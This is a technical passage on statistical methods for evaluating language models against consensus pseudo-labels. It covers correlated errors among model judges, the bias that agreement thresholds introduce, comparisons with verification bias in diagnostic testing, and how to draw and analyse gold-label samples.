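The majority answer was right on 72.0 percent of all items, about the same as the best single model's 71.8 percent. Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted about 94 percent. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, so shared difficulty, as measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explains little of the gap. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, which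 fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning concentrates a single model's errors on the same wrong answers.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most annotators isn't always wrong. The models may share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected, which could inflate the correlation. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

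The models Kohli studied have been superseded, but Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations between newer ones. These models had to pick the better of two responses, and all the panels below judged the same 400 pairs. The three-developer panel consisted of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
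| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The panel with the fewest effective votes also had the most accurate majority answers, so an evaluator should not choose a panel by its effective votes alone. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes because the small models made different mistakes, but they also made many more.

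The number of effective votes matters most when someone calculates how certain a result is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, treating the 1,000 votes as independent observations can overstate that certainty. Hossain and colleagues compared this method with treating each pair as one observation. In one category of questions, 28 percent of their simulated comparisons were statistically significant only when they counted the votes separately.

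### Contradictions that reveal shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without gold labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask two models about each claim separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if the evaluator doesn't know which. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on how often both models accept the same false claim.

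Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. The shared error rate is 10 percent, but without gold labels the evaluator can establish only that it is at least 6 percent. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so the evaluator can't distinguish them from correct answers without labels.

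The researchers prove that no better lower bound exists without further assumptions. If two models both say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, swapping which claim is true would make both models correct without changing their answers. The best upper bound without labels is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is far too high to be useful. For the models' own answers, the median upper bound was between 71 and 94 percent, depending on the dataset, while the true rate of shared errors was 2 to 33 percent.

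The tests covered 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models tended to answer "yes" too often, which produced many contradictions and made the method look better than it was. After correcting for this, the lower bound captured 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors. On three of the four datasets, 8 to 37 percent of what two models both accepted was false, and the method could establish that 2 to 11 percent was false.

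The bound is least useful for the most consistent models. A model trained to treat opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so the bound falls towards zero even if the model shares many errors with another. A bound near zero is therefore not evidence that two models make different mistakes. The evaluator also has to write the opposite claims correctly, because if both claims in a pair are true, the method counts two correct models as sharing an error.

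*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar idea for classifiers. If nothing can belong to both of two categories, a classifier that puts the same thing in both must be wrong at least once. The paper's method combines such constraints with agreement between classifiers to estimate accuracy.

### Choosing models from different developers

Picking models from different companies reduces shared errors, but only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that on Helm, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points.

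Models from different companies can also be near-copies of each other. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. CancerGUIDE's cross-model version, which needed only two of its eight configurations to agree, would have been vulnerable to a pair like this.

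Gorbett and colleagues measured how the rate of shared errors changes when models' errors are less correlated. For this comparison, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from each model's internal activations whether a claim is true, and used these instead of the models' written answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

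The formula for joint errors shows why the benefit is so small. If two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces joint errors to 6.8 percent. A less accurate model from another family can easily add more joint errors through its lower accuracy than it removes through its independence. Shared errors also varied much more between individual pairs than between the averages, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so measuring a particular pair on some labelled cases is better than relying on where the models come from.

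### Why another study found little overlap

Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, that the wrong answers a model repeats in every sample are often specific to that model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample.

This is much lower than Kim and colleagues' 60 percent, but that figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama, a much larger model, got right.

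Their definition of a shared error was also stricter than that of Kim and colleagues, who needed only one answer from each model. Llama had to repeat the mistake in all 15 samples. A model that gives a certain wrong answer 90 percent of the time has only about a 20 percent chance of doing that.

Together, these two differences could account for the whole gap. As an invented example, suppose Llama is wrong on 40 percent of Qwen's self-consistent errors, favours Qwen's wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, and repeats it in every sample in 40 percent of those. Llama would then give Qwen's wrong answer in every sample on 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6 percent of Qwen's self-consistent errors.

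How often models share a wrong answer also depends on the type of question. Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions that the models answered in their own words. Such questions usually have many more plausible wrong answers than the three on a Helm question, so two models that both get a novel's author wrong can name different people. On these questions, a second model may catch most of the first one's repeated errors. It will catch fewer when there are only a few possible answers, as in a yes/no judgement, or when both models have learned the same misconception.

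## How the agreement threshold leaves out hard cases

An evaluator worried about shared errors can raise the agreement threshold, so that a case gets a pseudo-label only when nearly all the samples or models agree. The remaining pseudo-labels are usually more accurate, but the dropped cases tend to be hard. The score then measures accuracy on cases that are easy for models, even if every remaining label is correct.

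The running example with 2,000 cases shows how large this effect can be. Suppose experts grade every retained answer, so that there are no labelling errors, and the evaluator lowers the threshold one band at a time:

| Bands retained | Model A: share of cases | Model A: accuracy | Model B: share of cases | Model B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.68 |
| High and middle | 85% | 0.71 | 92% | 0.66 |
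| All | 100% | 0.635 | 100% | 0.62 |

Model A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.635 although its answers never change. If c is the share of cases retained, r the accuracy on them and x the accuracy on the rest, true accuracy is cr + (1 − c)x. With perfect labels, the score is therefore too high by

r − cr − (1 − c)x = (1 − c)(r − x)

For Model A at the highest threshold, this is 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.3875) = 0.165.

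The term r − x also makes agreement useful as a sign of correctness. The better agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, the more dropping low-agreement cases inflates the score. In Ding's GPQA data, dropping the questions with an agreement rate below 0.8 would add 4 points to gpt-4.1's score, but 14 points to the score of gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning.

### Which cases drop out

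Problems that people have rated for difficulty provide some evidence that agreement selects easy cases. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 18,000 unlabelled mathematics problems, rated from 5 to 10 on a scale for competition problems. A model answered each problem twice. The researchers kept the problems on which the two answers matched, and some that the model could settle by reconsidering its answers. They trained the model on these and repeated the process with the remaining problems.

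The selected problems became harder from round to round. The average difficulty rating was 6.93 for the whole set, but in the third round it was 7.03 for problems selected by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.43 for those selected by a 7-billion-parameter model. These differences are modest, and the models also improved between rounds. Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is for a model, which can do poorly on problems that people find easy.

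In CancerGUIDE, the inconsistent cases often involved the same few clinical decisions. Unell and colleagues found that the five points where a model's ten runs most often diverged accounted for 40 percent of models' errors against the oncologists' labels. Most of the disagreements concerned tumour staging or whether the patient's care had followed the guidelines. A benchmark that drops inconsistent notes will probably contain too few of these decisions.

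Dropping disputed cases also makes human experts look more consistent. When the researchers excluded the two records with disputed guideline compliance, the oncologists' agreement rose from 64 percent (7 of 11) to 78 percent (7 of 9). They describe the higher figure as a realistic upper bound for models' performance.

### Wrong labels and missing cases

In practice, the retained labels contain errors as well. Suppose a group of models answers 1,000 cases and reaches a consensus on 600 of them. The evaluator grades another model against the consensus and drops the other 400 cases:

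| | Cases | Model matches consensus | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 600 | 540 | 480 |
| No consensus | 400 | – | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | – | 600 |

The proxy score is 540/600 = 0.90 and the true accuracy is 0.60, so the bias is 0.30. The model's accuracy on the 600 retained cases is 480/600 = 0.80, so wrong pseudo-labels account for 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 of the bias. The other 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 comes from leaving out the cases below the agreement threshold.

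In this example, if experts corrected all 600 pseudo-labels, the score would still be 20 points too high. If they instead labelled the 400 cases without a consensus and left the pseudo-labels alone, the score would be (540 + 120)/1,000 = 0.66, which is only 6 points too high.

If the 400 dropped cases have no labels, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.88, even with perfect labels on the rest. It would be 0.48 if the model were wrong on all the dropped cases and 0.88 if it were right on all of them.

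### Accuracy and coverage on six benchmarks

Tong and Gong (2026), in *MILES*, measured the accuracy of pseudo-labels and the share of questions that received one. Their system stores useful reasoning steps from questions on which a model's answers agree, and uses them to help with questions on which the answers disagree. The table gives their results for gpt-4.1-mini with ten samples per question. The last column is calculated from the others.

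| Benchmark | Questions retained | Pseudo-labels correct | Majority answers correct, all questions | Implied accuracy on dropped questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 442 of 500 | 97% | 89% | 31% |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 94% | 60% | 8% |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 76% | 54% | 24% |
| GPQA Diamond | 159 of 198 | 80% | 72% | 40% |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 181 of 200 | 88% | 83% | 32% |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 165 of 200 | 83% | 72% | 22% |

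On every benchmark, the model was much less accurate on the dropped questions. The last column is approximate because the accuracy on all questions is an average over several runs. Even with perfect labels for the retained questions, an evaluator who dropped the rest would overestimate accuracy by 5 points on MMLU-Pro physics and by 35 on AIME 2024.

Coverage (the share of cases retained) is not enough to estimate the bias, as the two AIME rows show. Coverage was nearly the same in both years, but the overestimate was 35 points in one and 23 in the other. With so few questions, chance could explain much of this difference. One of the 18 pseudo-labels for 2024 was wrong, compared with four of the 17 for 2025.

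The thresholds also differed between rows. Tong and Gong set each one slightly below the model's single-answer accuracy on a small labelled validation set. On the full benchmarks, single-answer accuracy was 87 percent for MATH-500 and 49 percent for AIME 2024. If the validation questions were typical, an answer needed more than 80 percent of the samples to pass on MATH-500, but only about half on AIME. A higher threshold on AIME would have retained fewer questions.

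Tong and Gong report using a temperature of zero for this model. Its answers still varied because commercial services do not reproduce long outputs exactly. A higher temperature would probably have put more questions below the threshold.

Removing the wrong pseudo-labels from the training data made no measurable difference to the system's accuracy on AIME 2025. Tong and Gong caution that agreement may not indicate correctness when the underlying model performs poorly, and say they have not yet tested the method on harder tasks.

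### Different models, different tests

If each model has its own threshold set, the models are graded on different cases. In the running example, Model A is 1.5 points more accurate than Model B across all 2,000 cases. When the evaluator keeps only the high band, A's lead grows to 12 points, because A is graded on its easiest 1,200 cases and B on its easiest 1,600. If the threshold is based on each model's own accuracy, the requirement for passing also differs, because a case needs less agreement to pass for a weaker model.

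Using one consensus set for all models avoids this problem, but the set depends on which models are in the pool. For example, a test might have 1,000 cases, half about surgery and half about drugs. Models X and Y are each right on 80 percent of the surgery cases and 40 percent of the drug cases. For models Z and W, these percentages are reversed. Each model's true accuracy is therefore 60 percent.

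A case enters the benchmark if at least two of the three models in the pool give the same answer. To leave wrong pseudo-labels out of the example, assume that two wrong answers never match, and that the models' errors are independent within each type of case. With X, Y and Z in the pool, 384 surgery cases and 272 drug cases get a pseudo-label, all of them correct. The scores are:

| Model | True accuracy | Pool of X, Y and Z | Pool of X, Z and W |
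|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| Y | 60% | 80% | – |
| Z | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| W | 60% | – | 80% |

Replacing Y with W reverses the ranking of X and Z, even though neither model has changed and every label is correct. The consensus set contains more of the cases that the two similar models can answer, so those models score higher.

In this example, as in CancerGUIDE's cross-model version, the graded models' answers also determine which cases get a label. An evaluator could build the consensus from outside models instead. A model's answers would then not affect which cases it is graded on, but a model that resembles the panel would still have an advantage. If the panel were two outside models with the same strengths as X, X would score 72 percent and Z 48 percent.

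The number of models also affects which cases are left out. Adding a model can bring in more cases if two matching answers are enough, but it can only remove cases if the rule requires unanimity. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on fewer than a third of the sentence pairs, and where they disagreed, their majority answer was right only about 63 percent of the time.

### Dropping, scoring as wrong, or giving partial credit

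An evaluator who doesn't want to drop inconsistent cases can count them as wrong, as Unell and colleagues did in their self-consistency version, or give them partial credit. With perfect labels on the high band, the three choices lead to different conclusions about models A and B:

| Treatment of the other cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Scored as wrong | 0.48 | 0.54 |
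| Half credit | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Graded by experts (true accuracy) | 0.635 | 0.62 |

Dropping the cases exaggerates A's lead, while scoring them as wrong puts B ahead because B answers more cases consistently. Half credit comes closest here because the two models are right on 39 and 38 percent of their dropped cases, not far from half. Half credit would be far too high for gpt-4.1-mini on AIME 2024, where the model was right on about 8 percent of its dropped cases. The evaluator needs gold labels from the dropped cases to know how much credit to give.

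Crediting each case with its agreement rate avoids a fixed threshold, but the total is right only if those rates are calibrated.

When all models share one consensus set, scoring the cases without a consensus differently changes the models' scores but not their ranking. In the 1,000-case example, counting the 400 such cases as wrong multiplies every model's score by 0.6, and giving half credit for them instead adds 0.2 to each of those reduced scores. Changing how these cases are scored therefore cannot correct a ranking that the choice of pool has distorted.

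Some medical tests return unclear results, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that discarding them will probably bias the estimated performance. One option it gives is to report the results twice, counting the unclear ones first as positive and then as negative. An evaluator can likewise count the dropped cases first as wrong and then as right. With perfect labels on the high band, this gives an accuracy range of 0.48 to 0.88 for Model A and 0.54 to 0.74 for Model B. The ranges overlap, so an evaluator cannot tell from the retained cases alone which model is more accurate.

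### The same mistakes in medical testing

Medical researchers call one version of this problem *spectrum bias*, which occurs when a study leaves out some kinds of patients. The FDA gives the example of studies that include very healthy people and people with severe disease but omit the cases in between, which are usually harder to diagnose. Such a study makes a test look more accurate than it is in ordinary use.

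*Verification bias* occurs when a test's result influences which patients receive the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses prostate cancer screening as an example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Researchers therefore learn little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

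An example in the FDA's guidance can be extended to show how this distorts the results. A new test gives 220 people the following results:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 44 | 1 |
| Negative test | 7 | 168 |

The test's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, is 44/51, or 86 percent. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition who test negative, is 168/169, or 99 percent. Suppose doctors examine all 45 people with a positive test but only 25 of the 175 with a negative one, and find the condition in one of those 25. Among the people examined, sensitivity appears to be 44/45, or 98 percent, and specificity 24/25, or 96 percent. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, in which checking only positive results overestimates sensitivity and underestimates specificity.

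In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that assumes unexamined people have the condition as often as examined people with the same test result. Each of the 25 people examined after a negative test counts as seven, so the one person found to have the condition becomes seven, and the estimated sensitivity returns to 44/51. The correction works if the decision to examine someone depended only on the test result. Even then, the estimate can vary widely when it depends on very few cases. A random draw of 25 people who tested negative would miss all seven who have the condition about a third of the time, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 100 percent. If the draw included two of them, it would be 76 percent.

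*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if verification depends only on the test result, the predictive values (the chances that a positive or negative result is correct) are unbiased without a correction. For a model, high agreement is like a positive result. If experts label only Model A's high-agreement answers, they correctly find that 80 percent are right, but they cannot estimate the model's overall accuracy or how many right answers the threshold misses. It misses 310 of Model A's 1,270 right answers.

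Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

In a related practice, called *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*, researchers double-check only the cases on which two tests disagree. In the FDA's example, a new test and an older, imperfect test agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9 percent. A definitive examination of the other nine shows that the new test was right about eight. If the researchers correct the older test's results for those eight people, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5 percent.

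The new test is right about 212 people, or 96.4 percent, so the original agreement rate was closer to its accuracy than the "corrected" rate was. Nobody examined the 211 people on whom the tests agreed, and both tests were wrong about seven of them. The procedure can only turn disagreements into agreements, so even settling the disagreements with a coin flip would improve the apparent result, as the FDA points out. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* treats this practice as a source of verification bias.

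An evaluator makes the same mistake by asking experts to check only the cases where a model differs from the consensus. The 1,000-case example has 60 such cases. Suppose experts find that the model was right on 10 of them and correct the key. The score then rises from 540/600 (0.90) to 550/600 (0.917), although the model's accuracy on the retained cases is only 0.80. The key is now more accurate, but the score is further from the model's true accuracy because the 70 wrong answers that the model and the consensus share remain unchecked. The FDA says that an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the cases on which the two tests agree.

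### What to report

An evaluator who uses a threshold should report the coverage and the counts next to the score. The FDA asks test makers to state how many subjects they planned to test, tested, included in the final analysis and omitted. For the 1,000-case example, the equivalent would be "540 of 600 cases with a consensus (90.0 percent); 400 of 1,000 cases not graded". A reader who saw only the 90 percent would not know that 400 cases were left out. For a cross-model key, the evaluator should also name the models in the pool and state whether they included the graded models.

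The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards lets them pick a favourable result. In the running example, Model A's lead over Model B ranges from 1.5 to 12 points, depending on the threshold. If the evaluator has to tune the threshold, they can do so on separate cases, as Tong and Gong did with their validation set. Where possible, the evaluator should compare models on the same cases.

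Results at several agreement thresholds show how much the proxy score depends on the threshold. If the score falls quickly as lower thresholds bring in more cases, accuracy on the cases still excluded is probably even lower. A flat score is less informative because accuracy may still be falling. A model graded against its own majority answers scores 100 percent on the retained cases at every threshold. When models share mistakes, scores against their consensus answers can also stay flat while accuracy falls.

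## Drawing the gold sample and testing the proxy against it

The evaluator can't detect a proxy score's bias from the score alone, at any threshold, and so needs gold labels. Which cases the evaluator labels matters as much as how many, because labels on 200 badly chosen cases can make a very biased proxy look accurate.

### How to draw the sample

1. Define the target population, for example every lung-cancer note a hospital wrote last year, and list any exclusions in advance.
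2. Draw cases at random from the whole population, including cases that fail the agreement threshold.
3. Have annotators answer each case without seeing any model's answer or agreement rate.
4. Have a second annotator independently label a random part of the sample, and a third person settle the disagreements.
5. Let annotators mark a case as impossible to answer, and report how many they mark.
6. Choose the threshold on other labelled cases, and keep those cases out of the test.

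Step 3 matters because people tend to accept a plausible answer when they are shown one. Model A, from the example with 2,000 cases, is right 63.5 percent of the time. If annotators saw its answers and accepted one in ten of the wrong ones, its measured accuracy would be 67.2 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark in which five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own judgment before they saw the automated analysis.

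Step 5 prevents annotators from inventing answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), physicians could answer "N/A" when a patient's notes lacked the information needed for a medical score, and a model that also declined to answer counted as correct. Dropping these cases would change the population again.

A medical study shows the error that skipping step 6 can cause. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, drew thousands of small simulated studies from the records of 44,503 people. In each one, they chose the cutoff with the highest Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) and measured accuracy on the same people. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies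 of 100 people, 4.9 points with 200 and 2.2 points with 500. Similarly, if an evaluator picks the agreement threshold that brings the proxy score closest to gold accuracy, the bias will look small on those labels because the threshold was chosen to make it small.

Some methods choose cases deliberately instead of sampling them at random. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a model's ratings correlate with human ratings, using 5 to 50 human-rated texts. It draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the model's correlation with other models is closest to its value on the full set. People then rate only that subset. This reduced the average error by 18.7 percent compared with a single random subset, although it gave the better estimate in only 54 percent of individual trials. The researchers deliberately gave up an unbiased estimate to get a smaller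 typical error. The method also assumes that a subset typical of agreement between models is typical of agreement with people, which is risky when the evaluator is testing for errors that models share.

### Labelling only the retained cases

Evaluators who label only the retained cases, because those have pseudo-labels to check, can miss a large bias in the proxy. Suppose Model A is graded on its 1,200 retained cases against a key from other models, as in the earlier example. It scores 0.783, while its accuracy is 0.80 on those cases and 0.635 on all cases. An evaluator who labels 200 random retained cases will typically estimate the bias at −0.017, with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.04, and the proxy will look excellent. Its actual bias as an estimate of accuracy on all cases is +0.148, because it leaves out the other 800 cases, which also had no chance of entering the sample.

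More labels of this kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. Weighting, as in the correction for verification bias, can correct an uneven sample, but not one that leaves out a group entirely. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, simulated medical studies in which doctors verified 80 percent of positive test results and 40 percent of negative ones. Each verified positive therefore counts as 1.25 people and each verified negative as 2.5. If doctors verified none of the negatives, there would be no verified negatives to weight.

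Labelling only the cases where two sources disagree, as in discrepant analysis, causes a similar problem. Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions about medical scores, with an answer key that came partly from GPT-4. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer five times and generally accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed. This gave new answers for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. Physicians then labelled 50 questions, chosen from those where the old and new answers differed most. The physicians agreed with the new answer on 74 percent and with the old one on 20 percent.

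This was a sensible use of physicians' time, since these were the labels most likely to need correcting. But neither percentage estimates the accuracy of a full answer key. The sample has no questions on which both keys gave the same wrong answer, and it probably has few or none of the 160 on which Gemini's runs did not agree.

### The bias test

With a random gold sample, the evaluator can compare the proxy's verdict with the gold verdict on each case. Under the rule that counts inconsistent cases as wrong, the proxy passes Model A's answer if the case is retained and fails it otherwise. A typical random sample of 200 cases would look like this:

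| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes it | 96 | 24 |
| Proxy fails it | 31 | 49 |

The proxy score in the sample is 120/200 = 0.60, and the gold accuracy is 127/200 = 0.635. The *paired difference* for each case is +1 if the proxy passes a wrong answer, −1 if it fails a right one, and 0 if its verdict is correct. The average difference, (24 − 31)/200 = −0.035, is the estimated bias.

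If m is the share of cases the proxy misjudges and b is the bias, the paired difference has a variance of m − b² per case. Here m is 55/200 = 0.275, so the variance is 0.275 − 0.035² = 0.274. The interval is

−0.035 ± 1.96 × √(0.274/200) = −0.035 ± 0.073

or −0.108 to +0.038. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects a value exactly when the matching 95 percent interval excludes it. This interval includes zero, so the test finds no significant bias.

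The gold accuracy has a variance of 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.232 per case, so the 200 labels give an estimate of 0.635 ± 0.067. This is slightly more precise than their estimate of the proxy's bias. To narrow the intervals to ±0.05, the evaluator needs about 360 labels for accuracy (1.96² × 0.232/0.05²) and about 420 for the bias. At CancerGUIDE's price of nearly $390 a label, 420 labels would cost about $160,000.

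These figures are for an evaluator who treats the 2,000 cases as a sample from a much larger population. If the evaluator cared only about those 2,000 and labelled a tenth of them, the intervals would be about 5 percent narrower.

### When testing the proxy costs more than measuring accuracy

The test needs more labels than measuring accuracy directly whenever m − b² is larger than a(1 − a), where a is the true accuracy. This makes it hard to save labels when the model is accurate. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, a(1 − a) is 0.0475, so a proxy with no bias has to misjudge less than 4.75 percent of the answers for the test to need fewer labels.

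The condition is simpler when written in terms of the agreement threshold. Let c be the share of cases kept, r the accuracy on those cases and x the accuracy on the rest.

1. The variance of the proxy's verdict is c(1 − c).
2. The covariance between the proxy's verdict and the gold verdict is cr − c(cr + (1 − c)x), which simplifies to c(1 − c)(r − x).
3. The variance of the difference between two quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The difference therefore varies more than the gold verdict alone if c(1 − c) is greater than 2c(1 − c)(r − x).
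4. Dividing by c(1 − c) leaves r − x < ½.

Testing the proxy therefore needs more labels than measuring accuracy unless the model's accuracy is at least 0.50 higher on retained cases than on the rest. For Model A, the gap is 0.80 − 0.3875 = 0.41. In Ding's GPQA data, it is between about 0.17 and 0.33 for all four setups. In Tong and Gong's results for gpt-4.1-mini, it is 0.40 on GPQA, 0.66 on MATH-500 and 0.86 on AIME 2024, so the test would need fewer labels on the two mathematics sets.

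When the gap is below one half, the evaluator can use fewer labels by not pairing. The proxy score on all 2,000 cases is known to be 0.60, and subtracting the sample's gold accuracy from it gives the bias to within about ±0.067, instead of the ±0.073 that pairing gives. The only unknown in this subtraction is the gold accuracy, so an evaluator who needs the accuracy of one model on one set of cases could report that and ignore the proxy. Testing the proxy makes sense if the evaluator wants to use it again for other models or combine it with the gold labels.

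### Finding no bias and showing that the bias is small

Model A's proxy passes the bias test with 200 labels, although it is biased by −0.035. With that many labels, the test would detect a bias of this size only about 16 percent of the time, and the evaluator would need about 1,750 labels to detect it 80 percent of the time. A biased proxy is more likely to pass when the gold sample is small, so "no significant bias" is weak evidence without the interval.

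To show that the bias is small, the evaluator sets a margin in advance and checks that the whole interval lies inside it. This is called an *equivalence test*. The common version uses a 90 percent interval, which makes the test a little easier to pass, but the figures here use 95 percent. The margin depends on the decision. A 5-point error could change whether a company releases a model, but it may not matter to a team discarding prototypes with accuracy below 30 percent.

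With 200 labels, Model A's interval is 0.146 wide, so it cannot fit between −0.05 and +0.05 even if the estimated bias is zero. The evaluator can work this out before paying for any labels. The table shows how many labels give an 80 percent chance of success, if the proxy misjudges 27.5 percent of cases:

| True bias | Margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.05 | about 1,160 |
| −0.035 | ±0.05 | about 9,550 |
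| −0.035 | ±0.10 | about 510 |

The second row is so expensive because the true bias is only 1.5 points inside the margin.

A company that is only worried about the proxy overstating accuracy can ignore the lower end of the interval. In the sample above, the upper end is +0.038, so 200 labels are enough to rule out an overstatement of more than 5 points.

### Sampling by agreement band

The evaluator can get more from the same number of labels by drawing a fixed number from each agreement band, a method called stratified sampling. The accuracy estimate is then the average of the bands' accuracies, weighted by each band's share of all cases. For Model A, this is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.635.

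The weights are essential if some bands get more than their proportional share of labels. An evaluator who labels the same number of cases in each band and takes an unweighted average would estimate Model A's accuracy as (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20)/3 = 0.50.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) derives the best way to divide human labels among groups of cases for an estimator that combines human and automatic labels. Within each of Model A's bands, the proxy gives every case the same verdict, so the rule reduces to a classic one from survey statistics, which says that the number of labels in a band should be proportional to the band's share of cases times the standard deviation of its gold verdicts. For a band with accuracy p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 for Model A's high and low bands and 0.5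 for the middle one.

| Allocation of 200 labels | High | Middle | Low | Half-width for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | varies | varies | varies | 0.067 |
| Proportional to band size | 120 | 50 | 30 | 0.059 |
| Best possible | 113 | 59 | 28 | 0.059 |
| Equal | 67 | 67 | 66 | 0.067 |

Proportional allocation does almost as well as the best possible allocation, and the evaluator can use it without knowing any band's accuracy. It needs about 280 labels for a half-width of 0.05, compared with 360 for a simple random sample. Equal allocation loses all of this gain over simple random sampling, though it measures accuracy within the low band better. The half-width for the bias is the same as for accuracy, since the proxy's verdict doesn't vary within a band.

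Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, proportional allocation is at least as precise as ignoring the bands. It adds no precision if neither the average gold verdict nor the average proxy verdict differs between bands.

They also suggest estimating the standard deviations from the automatic rater's confidence before anyone has labelled a case. The intervals remain valid even if that confidence is badly calibrated, and on three real datasets the method made them narrower. Agreement rates are a poor substitute for this confidence when a model makes many confident errors. Suppose Model A's average agreement rates are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 in the three bands. If we treated these as accuracies, we would allocate only 82 labels to the high band, because its answers seem nearly certain to be right. The half-width would then be 0.062, slightly wider than with proportional allocation.

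### Accuracy in each band

Band accuracies can expose a problem that the bias test misses. With 120, 50 and 30 labels, a typical sample gives:

| Band | Right | Average agreement rate | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 96 of 120 | 0.95 | 80% | 72% to 86% |
| Middle | 25 of 50 | 0.70 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| Low | 6 of 30 | 0.40 | 20% | 10% to 37% |

In every band, the agreement rate is above the interval for accuracy. The evaluator can conclude that the model is overconfident and that many retained answers are wrong. With the same 200 labels, the evaluator could not detect any bias in the overall estimate, because confident errors and inconsistent correct answers mostly cancel in the total.

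The sample in each band is small, so the choice of interval matters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95 percent intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 cases. The table above uses the Wilson interval instead. For an accuracy of p on n cases, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

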